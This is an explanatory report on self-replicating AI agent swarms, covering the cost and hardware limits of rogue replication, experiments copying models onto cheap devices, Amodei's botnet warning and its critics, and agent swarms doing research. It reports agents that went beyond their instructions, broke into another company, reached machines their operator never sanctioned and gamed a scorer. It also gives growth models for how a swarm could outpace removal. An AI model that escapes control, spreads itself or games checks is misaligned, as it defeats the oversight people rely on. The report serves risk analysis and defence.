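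Moving the weights is a smaller problem. Copying 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is common in data centres, and about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. An agent can sometimes avoid sending the weights itself. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face instead. That wouldn't work for a model with secret weights, and it would leave the swarm dependent on a website that could remove the file.

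An agent that can copy itself will not necessarily try to. Palisade's agents spread because the researchers told them to, and Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. This is somewhat reassuring about models acting on their own, but a person could still deliberately release an agent with instructions to spread.

How long the copies would last is much less certain. Palisade counted a copy as soon as it answered a request, and AISI's 2025 tests found that models were poor at keeping access to a machine once they had it. Servers with data-centre chips are also expensive, so an owner has good reason to find out why a hijacked one is busy.

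## What an ownerless swarm would cost to run and grow

Each copy needs memory, electricity and processing time for as long as it runs. The swarm's members could earn money to rent these, or they could steal them. Stealing costs almost nothing, but each copy then lasts only until the computer's owner finds and removes it.

The idea that AI agents might pay for their own spread goes back at least to May 2023. According to Pan and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described a loop then in which an AI system earns money, acquires resources, copies itself and improves itself, and the larger fleet earns more. METR, whose staff later investigated the July incident, worked through a similar loop in more detail.

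### METR's route from one loose model to a population

Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* at METR in November 2024. Their scenario begins when a model's weights leave its developer's control. The developer might release them, a thief might steal them, or the model might copy them out of the company. This step has already happened for open-weight models. An agent running on the weights then has to end up under nobody's control, either because a person set it free or because it stopped following instructions.

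The agent then has to get computers. It isn't a legal person, which complicates renting them from a cloud company, but METR doubted that basic identity checks would keep it out. It could also use gaming graphics cards, which METR estimated made up about 10% of the computing power available for inference.

The agent has to earn money to pay for the computers. METR's main example was business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to send a payment. METR estimated that rogue agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of this market. The FBI recorded about $2.9 billion in losses to this fraud in 2023, and 5% of that is about $145 million, so METR's estimate requires a somewhat larger market than the FBI counted.

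In the last stage, the agents spend their surplus on more computers and start more copies, which also earn money. METR also thought authorities would struggle to completely shut down a large, widely dispersed population.

METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication at any of these stages. But it gave the threat lower priority because it was unclear whether a large population of rogue agents would form in practice, and it focused more on other dangers, such as AI speeding up AI research inside companies. The doubt makes economic sense. If a rogue agent can make money from fraud, criminals using the same model can too, and they have bank accounts and can meet people in person. The rogue agents would have to compete with them for the same victims.

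### What has changed since 2024

The agents' technical skills have improved most. In laboratory tests they can now break into a prepared server and set up a working model there, which they mostly couldn't do in 2024. They can also work for longer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports METR's finding that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and says autonomous replication probably requires tasks lasting weeks. According to METR figures cited by Air and colleagues, the length of task agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, four doublings from GPT-5's release in August 2025 would bring the length to about 37 hours, nearly a working week, by December 2026. Two more would bring it to almost a month of working days by August 2027.

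There is much less evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their own costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that would own their earnings and copy themselves once they saved enough, mentions an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or about $1.19 an hour. The paper also notes that an agent without a personal identity would struggle to open a bank account, so it would have to deal with companies that accept cryptocurrency.

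A swarm needs little intelligence to buy its own servers. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes file-sharing servers that pay for their own hosting in Bitcoin and start new servers, guided only by economic settings that each one inherits from its parent. A person starts the first server and then leaves the network alone. The software has run on a replica of the Bitcoin network and the hosting market, so it hasn't yet had to find real customers. These servers also cost much less than those that capable language models need.

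### A simple model of growth

A few quantities determine whether a swarm that pays its way will grow. Suppose each copy earns *r* dollars an hour and costs *c* dollars an hour to run, and that starting a new copy costs *K* dollars. Each copy then saves r − c an hour, which pays for (r − c)/K of a new copy. If a share *d* of the copies is lost each hour, the population grows at the hourly rate

g = (r − c)/K − d

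and, when g is above zero, doubles every (ln 2)/g hours.

Suppose r is $20, c is $16, K is $1,000 and no copies are lost. These inputs are made up, because nobody has measured them for a real swarm. Each copy saves $4 an hour and can pay for another copy after 250 hours. The population grows at a rate of 0.004 an hour and doubles in about 173 hours, or just over a week. One copy would become a million in less than five months.

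Small changes make a big difference, because growth depends on the narrow gap between income and costs.

| Change to the example | Growth per hour | Effect on the population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | Doubles in 173 hours |
| Income falls from $20 to $18 | 0.002 | Doubles in 347 hours |
| Running cost rises from $16 to $20 | 0 | Stays the same |
| 0.3% of copies lost each hour | 0.001 | Doubles in 693 hours |
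| 0.5% of copies lost each hour | −0.001 | Halves in 693 hours |

The population shrinks once d exceeds 0.004. At that rate the average copy lasts 250 hours, which is how long it takes to pay for a replacement. Defenders can therefore stop the growth without finding every copy, as long as they remove copies, on average, before they have paid for a replacement. Raising the swarm's costs or lowering its income gives defenders more time to do so.

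The $16 running cost is realistic for a large model, but only at the lowest rental prices. In 2025, rental companies typically charged $2 to $3 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so a server with eight of them cost $16 to $24 an hour. At $2.50 per chip, the example swarm would stop growing, and at $3 each copy would lose $4 an hour. A gaming card with 24 GB of memory rented for roughly 30 to 60 cents an hour.

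The income is much harder to justify. The blogging agent earned about 6% of the assumed $20, and a second agent with another 2,000 posts would compete with the first for readers. The simple model ignores this competition and gives the millionth copy the same income as the first. If the swarm instead shared a fixed income of $145 million a year, the lower estimate for 5% of the email fraud, it would have about $16,500 an hour to spend, enough to run roughly 1,000 eight-chip servers but not to grow.

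A thousand servers could still host a large swarm. Each server needs only one copy of the weights to run many agents, because it can process their requests together. At 50 agents per server, the swarm would have 50,000, far more than took part in the July incident. So METR's claim that there is no decisive barrier to a large population is plausible even with this income limit, provided the agents can take that much money from human criminals.

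### How much memory a copy needs

Computing power limits how fast a model runs, but to run it at a useful speed, a computer also needs enough memory to hold its weights. The weights take up N × b/8 bytes, where N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and b is the number of bits per weight. Developers often train models with 16 bits per weight. Rounding each weight to 4 bits shrinks the file to a quarter of its 16-bit size, usually with some loss of quality.

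A model with a trillion weights needs 500 GB of memory to hold them at 4 bits per weight, which takes 21 gaming cards of 24 GB each. It also needs working memory to store results from the text it has already read, and agents on long jobs read a lot of text.

| Model | Number of weights | Memory at 4 bits per weight | 24 GB cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical large model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 21 |
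| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 61 GB | 3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 billion | 13 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 1 |

The eight-chip server in the growth example has 640 GB of memory, so it could hold the trillion-weight model with 140 GB to spare. Twenty-one gaming cards at 40 cents each would cost about half as much to rent, but they would need to be close together. A model split by layers has to pass its intermediate results from the first card to the last for each token, and it must finish that token before starting the next one in the same text. If the cards were in 21 different homes and each transfer took a twentieth of a second, one token would take about a second. A 500-token reply would take nearly nine minutes. The model could work on several texts at once to make better use of the cards, but each agent would still be slow.

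Home computers also go offline. If each of the 21 machines is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 21 are available at once only 34% of the time. The swarm could keep spare machines ready to take over, but it would have to hijack or rent more of them.

Large files also make a swarm easier to notice. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the cybersecurity specialist Jamieson O'Reilly said of Palisade's experiments that sending 100 GB through a company's network after every break-in would be very conspicuous. He thought a network with even moderate monitoring would be much harder for such agents than the laboratory was.

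These numbers partly support John Thickstun's view that the smartest models need massive data centres. Gulf News also quotes him as saying that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. However, a model of a trillion weights needs only one expensive server, and cloud companies rent out many of those. A model ten times as large would need 5,000 GB, or eight such servers with fast links between them. A swarm would find those much harder to rent or hijack unnoticed. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so it isn't clear which case applies to those models.

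### What smaller open-weight models change

Smaller models cost less to run and to copy. A model with 27 billion weights fits on one gaming card, which rents for about 40 cents an hour instead of $16. An agent that earned only $1.19 an hour, like the blogging one, could then save about 80 cents an hour. If a new copy cost $200 to start, the population would grow at 0.004 an hour, the same rate as in the example above. But a small model might not be able to earn even $1.19 an hour, let alone deal with a suspicious hosting company.

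Air and colleagues expect the hardware barrier to fall. A rogue agent from a leading company would have to take its own weights with it or recreate them, unless it switched to a smaller open-weight model or trained one on its own outputs (distillation). Smaller models could run on more machines, but they would be less capable than the original and might lack the skills the swarm needs to keep those machines.

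Anthropic's October experiments tested how small the machines could be. Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from copying themselves between cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and TV boxes. They based this on three sets of tests, none of which showed a small model completing the whole process.

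*Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, from volny.centrum.cz, first tested whether a small model could set up inference on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B managed this on 8 of 9 types, ranging from small hobbyist computers to data-centre chips. When each generation left notes for the next about what had worked, the model's success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. As with the agents in *SIA*, the improvement came from better instructions, and the weights did not change.

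For the next test they split Gemma 4 26B across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, because no single box had enough memory. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* puts the price of a box at about $55, so the hardware for one copy cost around $825. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token reply would take about 21 minutes. That is too slow for an interactive job but might be fast enough for a program that can wait for days.

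The third test came closest to self-replication. An agent had to spread through eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, each with an open port that required no login. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 was far too big to run on the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device it reached. In Palisade's tests, Claude also copied a different model rather than itself.

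Critics objected to this. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, said the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections. Kurtzer's description is fair for the combined result, but Zhou and Freeman had already given the open ports as a reason to treat their success rate as an upper bound. The open ports are also less artificial than they sound, because some TV boxes left the factory with the same weakness and a botnet called Kimwolf had exploited it, according to Volny.centrum.cz.

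Zhou and Freeman's forecast assumes that small models will keep improving at their past rate. If they do, one should match GLM-5.2's performance on this test by the end of 2026, though the researchers call this estimate rough. A model that can organise the copying would then fit on cheap hardware, but its test performance wouldn't show that it could get through a real device's defences or earn any money.

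### Two million devices, forty chips

Even a successful household swarm would have very little computing power. Kimwolf infected more than 2 million devices, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study. Anthropic estimated that a botnet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model. That is one copy per 15 devices, the same ratio as in the TV-box test. Together, those copies would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100 chips.

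At 2025 prices, anyone could rent 40 H100s for $80 to $120 an hour, so someone who only wanted that much AI labour would have no reason to hijack 2 million devices. The devices are useful because they are scattered across many homes and networks, no single switch turns them all off, and they can take part in ordinary botnet attacks that need very little computing. A swarm of this kind would be hard to remove and could be a serious nuisance, but it would have a small fraction of the computing power that OpenAI gave its agents in July.

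A slow swarm is also easier to outpace. Preparing inference took 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 for the larger one, according to Volny.centrum.cz, and Zhou and Freeman expect a household swarm to double over a period of days. By isolating networks infected with Mirai, a 2016 botnet, internet providers removed 92% of the infections in 14 days, according to *Anthropic предупреждает*. At a steady rate, that is a loss of about 0.75% of the remaining copies every hour, so a swarm would have to double in less than about 92 hours, before losses, to keep growing.

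By this measure, a swarm of the smaller models might grow faster than the clean-up could remove it, but a swarm of the larger models might not. The preparation times leave out finding new devices, breaking into them and transferring the weights, all of which would slow the swarm. The 92% applies to networks that providers had isolated. If providers acted on only half of the infected homes, the average loss would start at about 0.38% an hour, and the swarm could survive by doubling every week. The loss rate would then fall, because a growing share of the surviving copies would be on networks where nobody was removing them.

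If a swarm steals its computers, money no longer limits the number of copies. The growth formula then needs only one change, which is to replace (r − c)/K with the number of new working copies that each existing copy makes per hour. The Toronto worm already worked this way, which is why Clark called it self-sustaining in *Import AI 467*. In the real world, its growth would depend on how many computers it could find to steal and how long their owners took to notice.

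### Amodei's botnet warning

Dario Amodei's September essay made a much bolder forecast than the October study. He argued from the July incident, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and some sacrificed themselves for the group. The damage was small, but Amodei thought an equally misaligned but much more capable swarm could cause a catastrophe. He also thought AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. He therefore worried that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

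He was warning about what could happen if companies carried on at the same pace, and he used the warning to argue for slowing down. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He said Anthropic would take the first step on its own.

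The argument is strongest on motive and hacking ability, because the July agents had already gone beyond their instructions and broken into another company. But OpenAI supplied their computing power, and Amodei didn't explain where agents would get it once a company tried to switch them off.

There are two ways to fill the gap. The swarm might stay in the company's data centre and control a botnet made of ordinary malware. The hijacked devices wouldn't need to run a language model, so even a cheap router could take part, and the swarm could grow very large without solving the memory problem. But the company could still shut down the agents. The malware might then keep spreading, as older worms have, but nothing would devise new attacks. The agents might instead move onto the hijacked machines. They would then survive a shutdown at the company, but they would need enough suitable hardware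 to hold their weights, which makes a persistent swarm harder to imagine than a persistent botnet.

Security specialists mostly objected to the scale of the claim. Numa Dhamani told Sabin that even AI agents would find it nearly impossible and very expensive to take over the whole internet, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch complained that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they never have to show how to get "from the concept to reality". His criticism is fair, because the essay moved from a break-in at one company to control of the internet without describing the steps between them, but it isn't evidence that those steps are impossible.

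Rob T. Lee objected that the need for a model and computing power restrains a swarm. Kevin Hamlen, who directs a cybersecurity institute at the University of Texas at Dallas, similarly told CBS News that he didn't expect the danger to arrive until criminals had enough dedicated computing power for long enough.

In October the security company Symantec published a finding that weakens this objection a little. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes a criminal agent designed to run on other people's AI models, using exposed servers and stolen access keys, so that the victims pay. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including breaking into systems and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. Symantec had caught it in the summer with a decoy server that looked like an unprotected AI service.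 The decoy didn't carry out the agent's commands, so Symantec learned what the attackers had planned but not how well it would have worked.

Stolen access changes who pays, but it doesn't remove Lee's leash altogether. A provider that notices a stolen key can cancel it, and the owner of an exposed server can disconnect it. As before, a swarm could replace what it loses as long as it grows fast enough, which here means finding new victims faster than the old ones notice. The agent also had human operators, who gave it a goal and stood to collect the money.

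Other specialists thought a swarm could be dangerous without affecting the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. A faulty update from one cybersecurity company had that kind of impact in 2024 without any attacker, when it grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, as Gulf News recalls. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, said a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making fairly good decisions very quickly could cause serious disruption. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack wouldn't have to reach the whole internet to be a disaster.

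Madduluri and Nelson make the stronger case about damage. An attack on a major software supplier might need only a few days of computing, and the victims would be harmed whether or not the swarm could support itself afterwards. Dhamani and Lee are more convincing about a takeover of the internet, since the swarm would have to hold an enormous number of varied machines while their owners tried to remove it. Large damage is possible long before an ownerless swarm is, although Amodei's essay treated damage and takeover as parts of one scenario.

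The October study added detail to the warning but didn't confirm it. Even a botnet as large as Kimwolf would contain only a tiny share of the billions of devices on the internet. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) judged the threat less new than it seems. IBTimes UK reports that even Markwayne Mullin said he was 98% certain the November outages weren't cyberattacks.

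On hacking ability, though, the evidence has shifted toward Amodei's view. By December GPT-6.2 Astra could break into AISI's hardened test network for about $168 of computing per run. An agent that pays $16 an hour for its server could save that much in less than two days at the $4 an hour assumed above. The cost of an attack therefore looks like a weaker constraint than the cost of keeping a capable model running somewhere its owner can't switch it off.

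## Agent swarms that do scientific research

A swarm that could keep itself running would still need to do research to improve itself. In July, OpenAI's agents studied their scorer in a way that resembled a research project. The incident made Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), two researchers at Purdue University, wonder what similar agents would do with a problem worth solving. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes giving agents a field to work in, a library of papers and an instruction to keep making progress.

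The agents ran in Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming harnesses. Most used Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which were among the most capable public models in September 2026, and the earliest runs used GPT-5.6 Sol. Thousands of agents ran from one computer over a few weeks, though one prompt allowed no more than 15 to work at once. The researchers paid for four subscriptions at $200 a month each. At pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

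Gusev and Bernal Neira chose the areas, provided software licences and set rules for checking results. They restarted sessions, decided when to ask for papers or formal proofs, and picked which of the agents' suggested topics to write up. They made general requests about relevance and presentation, but didn't comment on any particular result.

They say they supplied no scientific ideas, which is nearly true. Some prompts included example directions that the agents were free to ignore, and others based the scope on Bernal Neira's own research interests. An expert's choice of scope can point agents towards problems where progress is possible.

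### How the swarm worked

The agents usually began by building the library, where they found open problems and methods for working on them. A lead agent then chose a direction. It could start other agents to suggest ideas, search for earlier work, write code or attempt a proof.

The agents shared their work through notes in a common folder. They were prompted to record small findings and failed attempts as well as successes, so that an agent with no memory of earlier work could continue it.

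When the researchers asked for a paper, one agent wrote a section and five new agents reviewed it separately. The lead agent decided which criticisms were valid, and another agent made the corrections. If the reviews found a major problem, five more followed, and this continued until a round found no major problems. The whole paper then went through the same process. The reviewers had no memory of the work, so they were less likely to repeat the writer's reasoning. Some also ran on a different company's model. The researchers estimate that writing up the results this way took more computing than finding them.

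The agents checked numerical results by repeating the calculation or doing it another way. They wrote some mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents had instructions to look for something more important after each publishable result, and to stop only when a person interrupted them or a subscription reached its usage limit. Gusev and Bernal Neira think the swarm spent most of those weeks waiting for the limits to reset. These limits are a mild example of the leash that Rob T. Lee described, because the companies could halt the whole swarm by rationing access to their models.

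### What it produced

The largest area was mixed-integer nonlinear programming, which means finding the best solution when some quantities must be whole numbers and the relationships between them aren't straight lines. For example, an engineer might have to decide how many pumps to install and how fast to run each one. The agents also worked on quantum algorithms for optimisation and on four areas of physical science.

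| Area | Output | Pages | One of the agents' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming | 14 drafts, 8 sets of notes | 937 | A published conjecture about simplified versions of these problems is false |
| Quantum interior-point methods | 5 drafts, 9 topics in a joint summary, 1 set of notes | 567 | An analysis of one quantum algorithm fails in two places |
| Molecular thermodynamics | 1 draft, 3 sets of notes | 49 | A heat reservoir can be smaller than earlier results required |
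| Transport theory | 1 draft, 1 set of notes | 54 | Knowing where defects lie changes how well a surface can be designed |
| Aggregation kinetics | 1 draft, 1 set of notes | 59 | There are exact limits on how far two ways of sampling clumping particles can differ |
| Catalysis | 8 proposed programmes of experiments | 33 | Published data show nearly twice the output from one reaction when a water-repelling polymer is present |

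Excluding the catalysis proposals, the experiment produced 45 potential papers, 22 of which are complete drafts. The two optimisation areas account for 37 of the 45, so the experiment is better evidence of depth in the researchers' own specialty than of breadth across science.

Most of the claims are incremental advances, which can be useful to specialists but are not breakthroughs. For example, earlier work in thermodynamics had shown that a reservoir whose size grows as N² is large enough for a system of size N to behave in the standard way. In their draft, the agents argue that the right scale for the systems they study is N^(3/2), which is a hundred times smaller when N is 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

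### How much anyone checked

The researchers read only part of the output and found no major scientific error in it. They estimate that a proper review would take at least three working days for each of the 53 papers and programmes, or more than seven months for one person. At pay-per-use prices, the computing cost about $330 for each potential paper. Even at $200 a day, a specialist's review of one would cost at least $600.

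By the researchers' own count, agents had proved the main results of five potential papers in Lean and some of the results of another 13. All 18 papers were in the two optimisation areas. Nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the claims in the drafts.

The best-documented error was in a program for checking lower bounds. A lower bound shows that no solution to a problem can have a value below a certain number. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later review, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. Only 188 of the bounds passed a recheck, and a new attempt with the repaired program certified 203. The arguments for the rejected bounds were invalid, but the bounds themselves weren't shown to be false.

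The agents corrected this error before any person had looked at it, and Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the same is true of every other error they know about. That is encouraging, but nobody has independently reviewed all the work, so we don't know how many errors the agents missed.

There is also evidence that agents can produce convincing work that fails expert review. In another study they cite, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent six days on two open research problems, and experts rejected both of its papers. A second attempt at one of the problems, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Newer models are much better at scientific tasks. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 research tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 10%, Sol 22% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. But it is easier to measure whether a model can complete set tasks than whether it has found something new and worthwhile, so experts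 still need to read the Purdue drafts.

### Two mathematical proofs and what people contributed

Agents have also helped to solve much harder problems than those in the Purdue experiment. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every value of s that makes the function zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This would mean that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof on 20 November 2026 after months of work with Claude.

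Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler part of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

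Alpöge therefore chose the problem, the starting point and the main route, while Claude supplied the steps that he considered crucial. He admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument, and that his description of them might make no sense because it relied on a machine-written summary. These accounts describe an expert working with a model rather than a swarm, so the proof is strong evidence of what a model can do with good guidance but offers little evidence about cooperation among agents.

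In August, Claude had made less progress on the same problem with much less guidance. An Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked it to try to prove the hypothesis, and Anthropic describes the employee's messages as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Claude generated more than 600 ideas and coordinated about 60 agents. It proved that more than 66% of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann conjectured they all do, up from a previous best of about 42%. Some agents looked for counterexamples, while others searched 54 papers for earlier versions of the result or proved it again from scratch. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined the work, and another employee helped Claude write the proof in Lean. Alpöge's guidance probably helped Claude get further in November, but Claude may also have improved by then.

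Google DeepMind's December proof is a clearer test of a team of agents. Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this isn't true in some larger number systems. If √−5 is allowed, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Mathematicians use a finite collection of elements, called a class group, to measure how badly the rule fails.

In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted statistical patterns in these groups. One prediction concerned the number systems formed by adding the square root of a negative whole number. On average, their class groups should contain exactly two elements whose fifth power is the identity, the group's equivalent of the number 1. The identity is always one of these elements. If every group had either one or five of them, an average of two would mean that a quarter of the groups had five.

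A DeepMind system called Cogentic, running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved this case. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at DeepMind and Concordia University, guided the system. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) puts his main contribution later, which suggests that he did not supply the main idea.

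Before this, nobody had proved even that the average stayed below some fixed number as the calculation included more systems. Cogentic first proved that it could grow only very slowly, then that it had a fixed upper limit. The research team pushed for the exact value, and the agents eventually proved that it was 2. Pagano only then understood the proof well enough to identify its central idea. He generalised the idea from 5 to every odd prime and gave it back to the agents, who used it to prove further results, including those in a 70-page companion paper.

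In the Cohen–Lenstra case, people set the target and later made the method more general, but the agents found the first proof. The Riemann case started with a human idea, which the model then carried out.

### Why cheap checking matters

Alpöge said a machine-written version of his proof was more than 250,000 pages long, so he instead released about 17 million lines of Lean, which were also too many for anyone to read. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean announced that it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Lean uses a small program, called a kernel, to check that each step follows from the rules of logic. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof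 may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team later shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines.

Lean can also guide agents while they work. In DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a language model writes part of a proof, Lean checks it, and the model uses any error message in its next attempt. The system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. A much simpler version, with only the model and Lean, could also prove all nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. On these problems, a good model and a reliable checker seem to have mattered more than elaborate coordination between agents.

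An earlier DeepMind system, Aletheia, wrote its answers in ordinary language, so someone had to work out which were right. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that when researchers tried Aletheia on Erdős problems in December 2025, 137 of the 200 answers they could clearly grade were wrong. AlphaProof Nexus failed on an even larger share of its problems, but Lean rejected those failures automatically.

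A simple formula shows how much this matters. If an attempt costs *a* dollars, checking it costs *k* dollars and a share *p* of attempts succeed, the average cost of one correct result is

(a + k)/p

Suppose an attempt costs $5 and one in a hundred succeeds. If checking is almost free, a correct result costs about $500 on average. If each check is a $1,000 laboratory experiment, a correct result costs $100,500. If the experiments also take a week each and run one at a time, finding a correct result takes nearly two years on average. Running them at the same time would be faster, but it wouldn't save money, and the agents couldn't use one result to plan the next experiment.

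This helps explain why the Purdue swarm got further in theory than in catalysis. It could finish and check some theorems within weeks, but its laboratory programmes were still proposals because nobody had run the experiments.

Large training runs are also expensive to check. A computer can run the whole experiment, but the agents may have to train several models from scratch to find out whether one change helped. The answer can depend on the size of the models or on which costs the agents count.

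Even a proof checker can't confirm that the agents proved the right thing. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe another research swarm in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. In a separate project, people found that a statement about a class of mathematical objects was trivially true because the only object in the class was zero. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim. This is usually manageable because a theorem's statement is much shorter than its proof, but it is harder when agents have invented both the question and the definitions.

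### Organising thousands of research agents

More agents produce more attempts, but they may all try the same thing. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a study in which only about 200 of 4,000 research ideas from language models (5%) were not duplicates.

Sharing notes can reduce this waste, but if every agent sees a promising result immediately, they may all pursue it and abandon better ideas that need more time. Asaria and colleagues cite research showing that groups that share everything at once often settle on an answer too early, and sometimes on the wrong one.

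Shared mistakes weaken review just as they weaken a vote among copies of one model. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. If each judge had a 30% chance of missing an error, nine independent judges would all miss it about once in 50,000 cases, but two would both miss it 9% of the time.

Cogentic tries to deal with duplication and shared mistakes. According to 新智元, a coordinating agent sends groups of agents in different directions. Some reviewers examine each draft separately, while others compare drafts to find shared mistakes. The reviewers treat every step as wrong until someone proves it. The system also keeps a record of verified partial results and dead ends, so a failed proof can still help the next attempt. The coordinator isn't allowed to favour any particular mathematical approach,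 which should make it less likely to steer every agent towards the same idea.

Asaria and colleagues, who work at the Canadian company Transformer Lab, propose a looser structure for much larger groups. In this "society", agents compete for computing time much as scientists compete for grants. They compare it with three common structures. A pipeline takes one project through fixed stages. A planner tells every agent what to do, so it has to guess in advance which questions will be fruitful. A swarm, which they define more narrowly than this report does, has no formal organisation.

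In total, about 10,000 agents have done research in Research City, a test system. A few hundred act as principal investigators, each able to direct roughly a hundred others. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget, and each investigator decides whether to submit a proposal. Three AI judges score the proposals on method, value and boldness. Other agents act as sceptics, who can win funding to repeat or challenge published results but can't exchange messages with the agents whose work they check.

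In the early rounds, investigators submitted about 150 proposals and a few dozen received funding. The mayor asked the investigators to improve how language models are trained. Several groups tried training a small model first and then enlarging it. The first results were hard to interpret because one group couldn't say whether to count the computation used to train the small model, and another found that its conclusion depended on how it measured computation.

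A group of agents that had taken no part in the early work proposed to rebuild the experiment and count all the computing it used. The group trained three models by each method and found that the enlarged model matched the quality of an ordinary one with about 30% less computing, a difference far too large to be chance. But other groups that tested the idea didn't all agree, so the mayor announced another round of funding to resolve the question. The agents had organised useful follow-up work without anyone assigning it, but having more agents didn't remove the need for further slow, expensive training runs.

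The society had its own problems. One small funding call attracted nearly a hundred proposals because agents could write them so easily. An agent looking through the jobs running on the shared computers also mistook another group's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. This kind of error could make one finding look like two independent ones.

It isn't yet clear that a society works better than simpler arrangements. Asaria and colleagues haven't compared it with a swarm or a planner using the same amount of computing. They cite an earlier experiment in which 16 agents with principal investigators and review panels produced more novel and higher-quality findings than independent agents on the same budget, but that group was much smaller than Research City.

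The mayor also keeps control of the total computing budget. Agents could in principle rewrite the funding calls and review rules, but they can't give themselves more chips by editing text. Asaria and colleagues see the budget as the natural point of human control. This control would work only while the agents had no other source of computing, and the July agents had already shown that a group could reach machines its operator never meant it to use.

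## Training a model on computers spread across the internet

The agents in Research City could test ways of training a better model only because a person had given them chips. A swarm without a data centre would have to rent or steal computers and connect them over the internet. Several companies have trained language models on scattered computers, though with the owners' consent. Their results are the best evidence on whether such a swarm could train a better model than the one it started with.

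### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In the simplest form of ordinary training, every machine holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the text. Each machine calculates how the weights should change, then the machines average these changes and all apply the same update before any of them continues. Without this step, the copies would diverge, and a correction calculated on one copy might make another worse. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips have to update one another several times a second.

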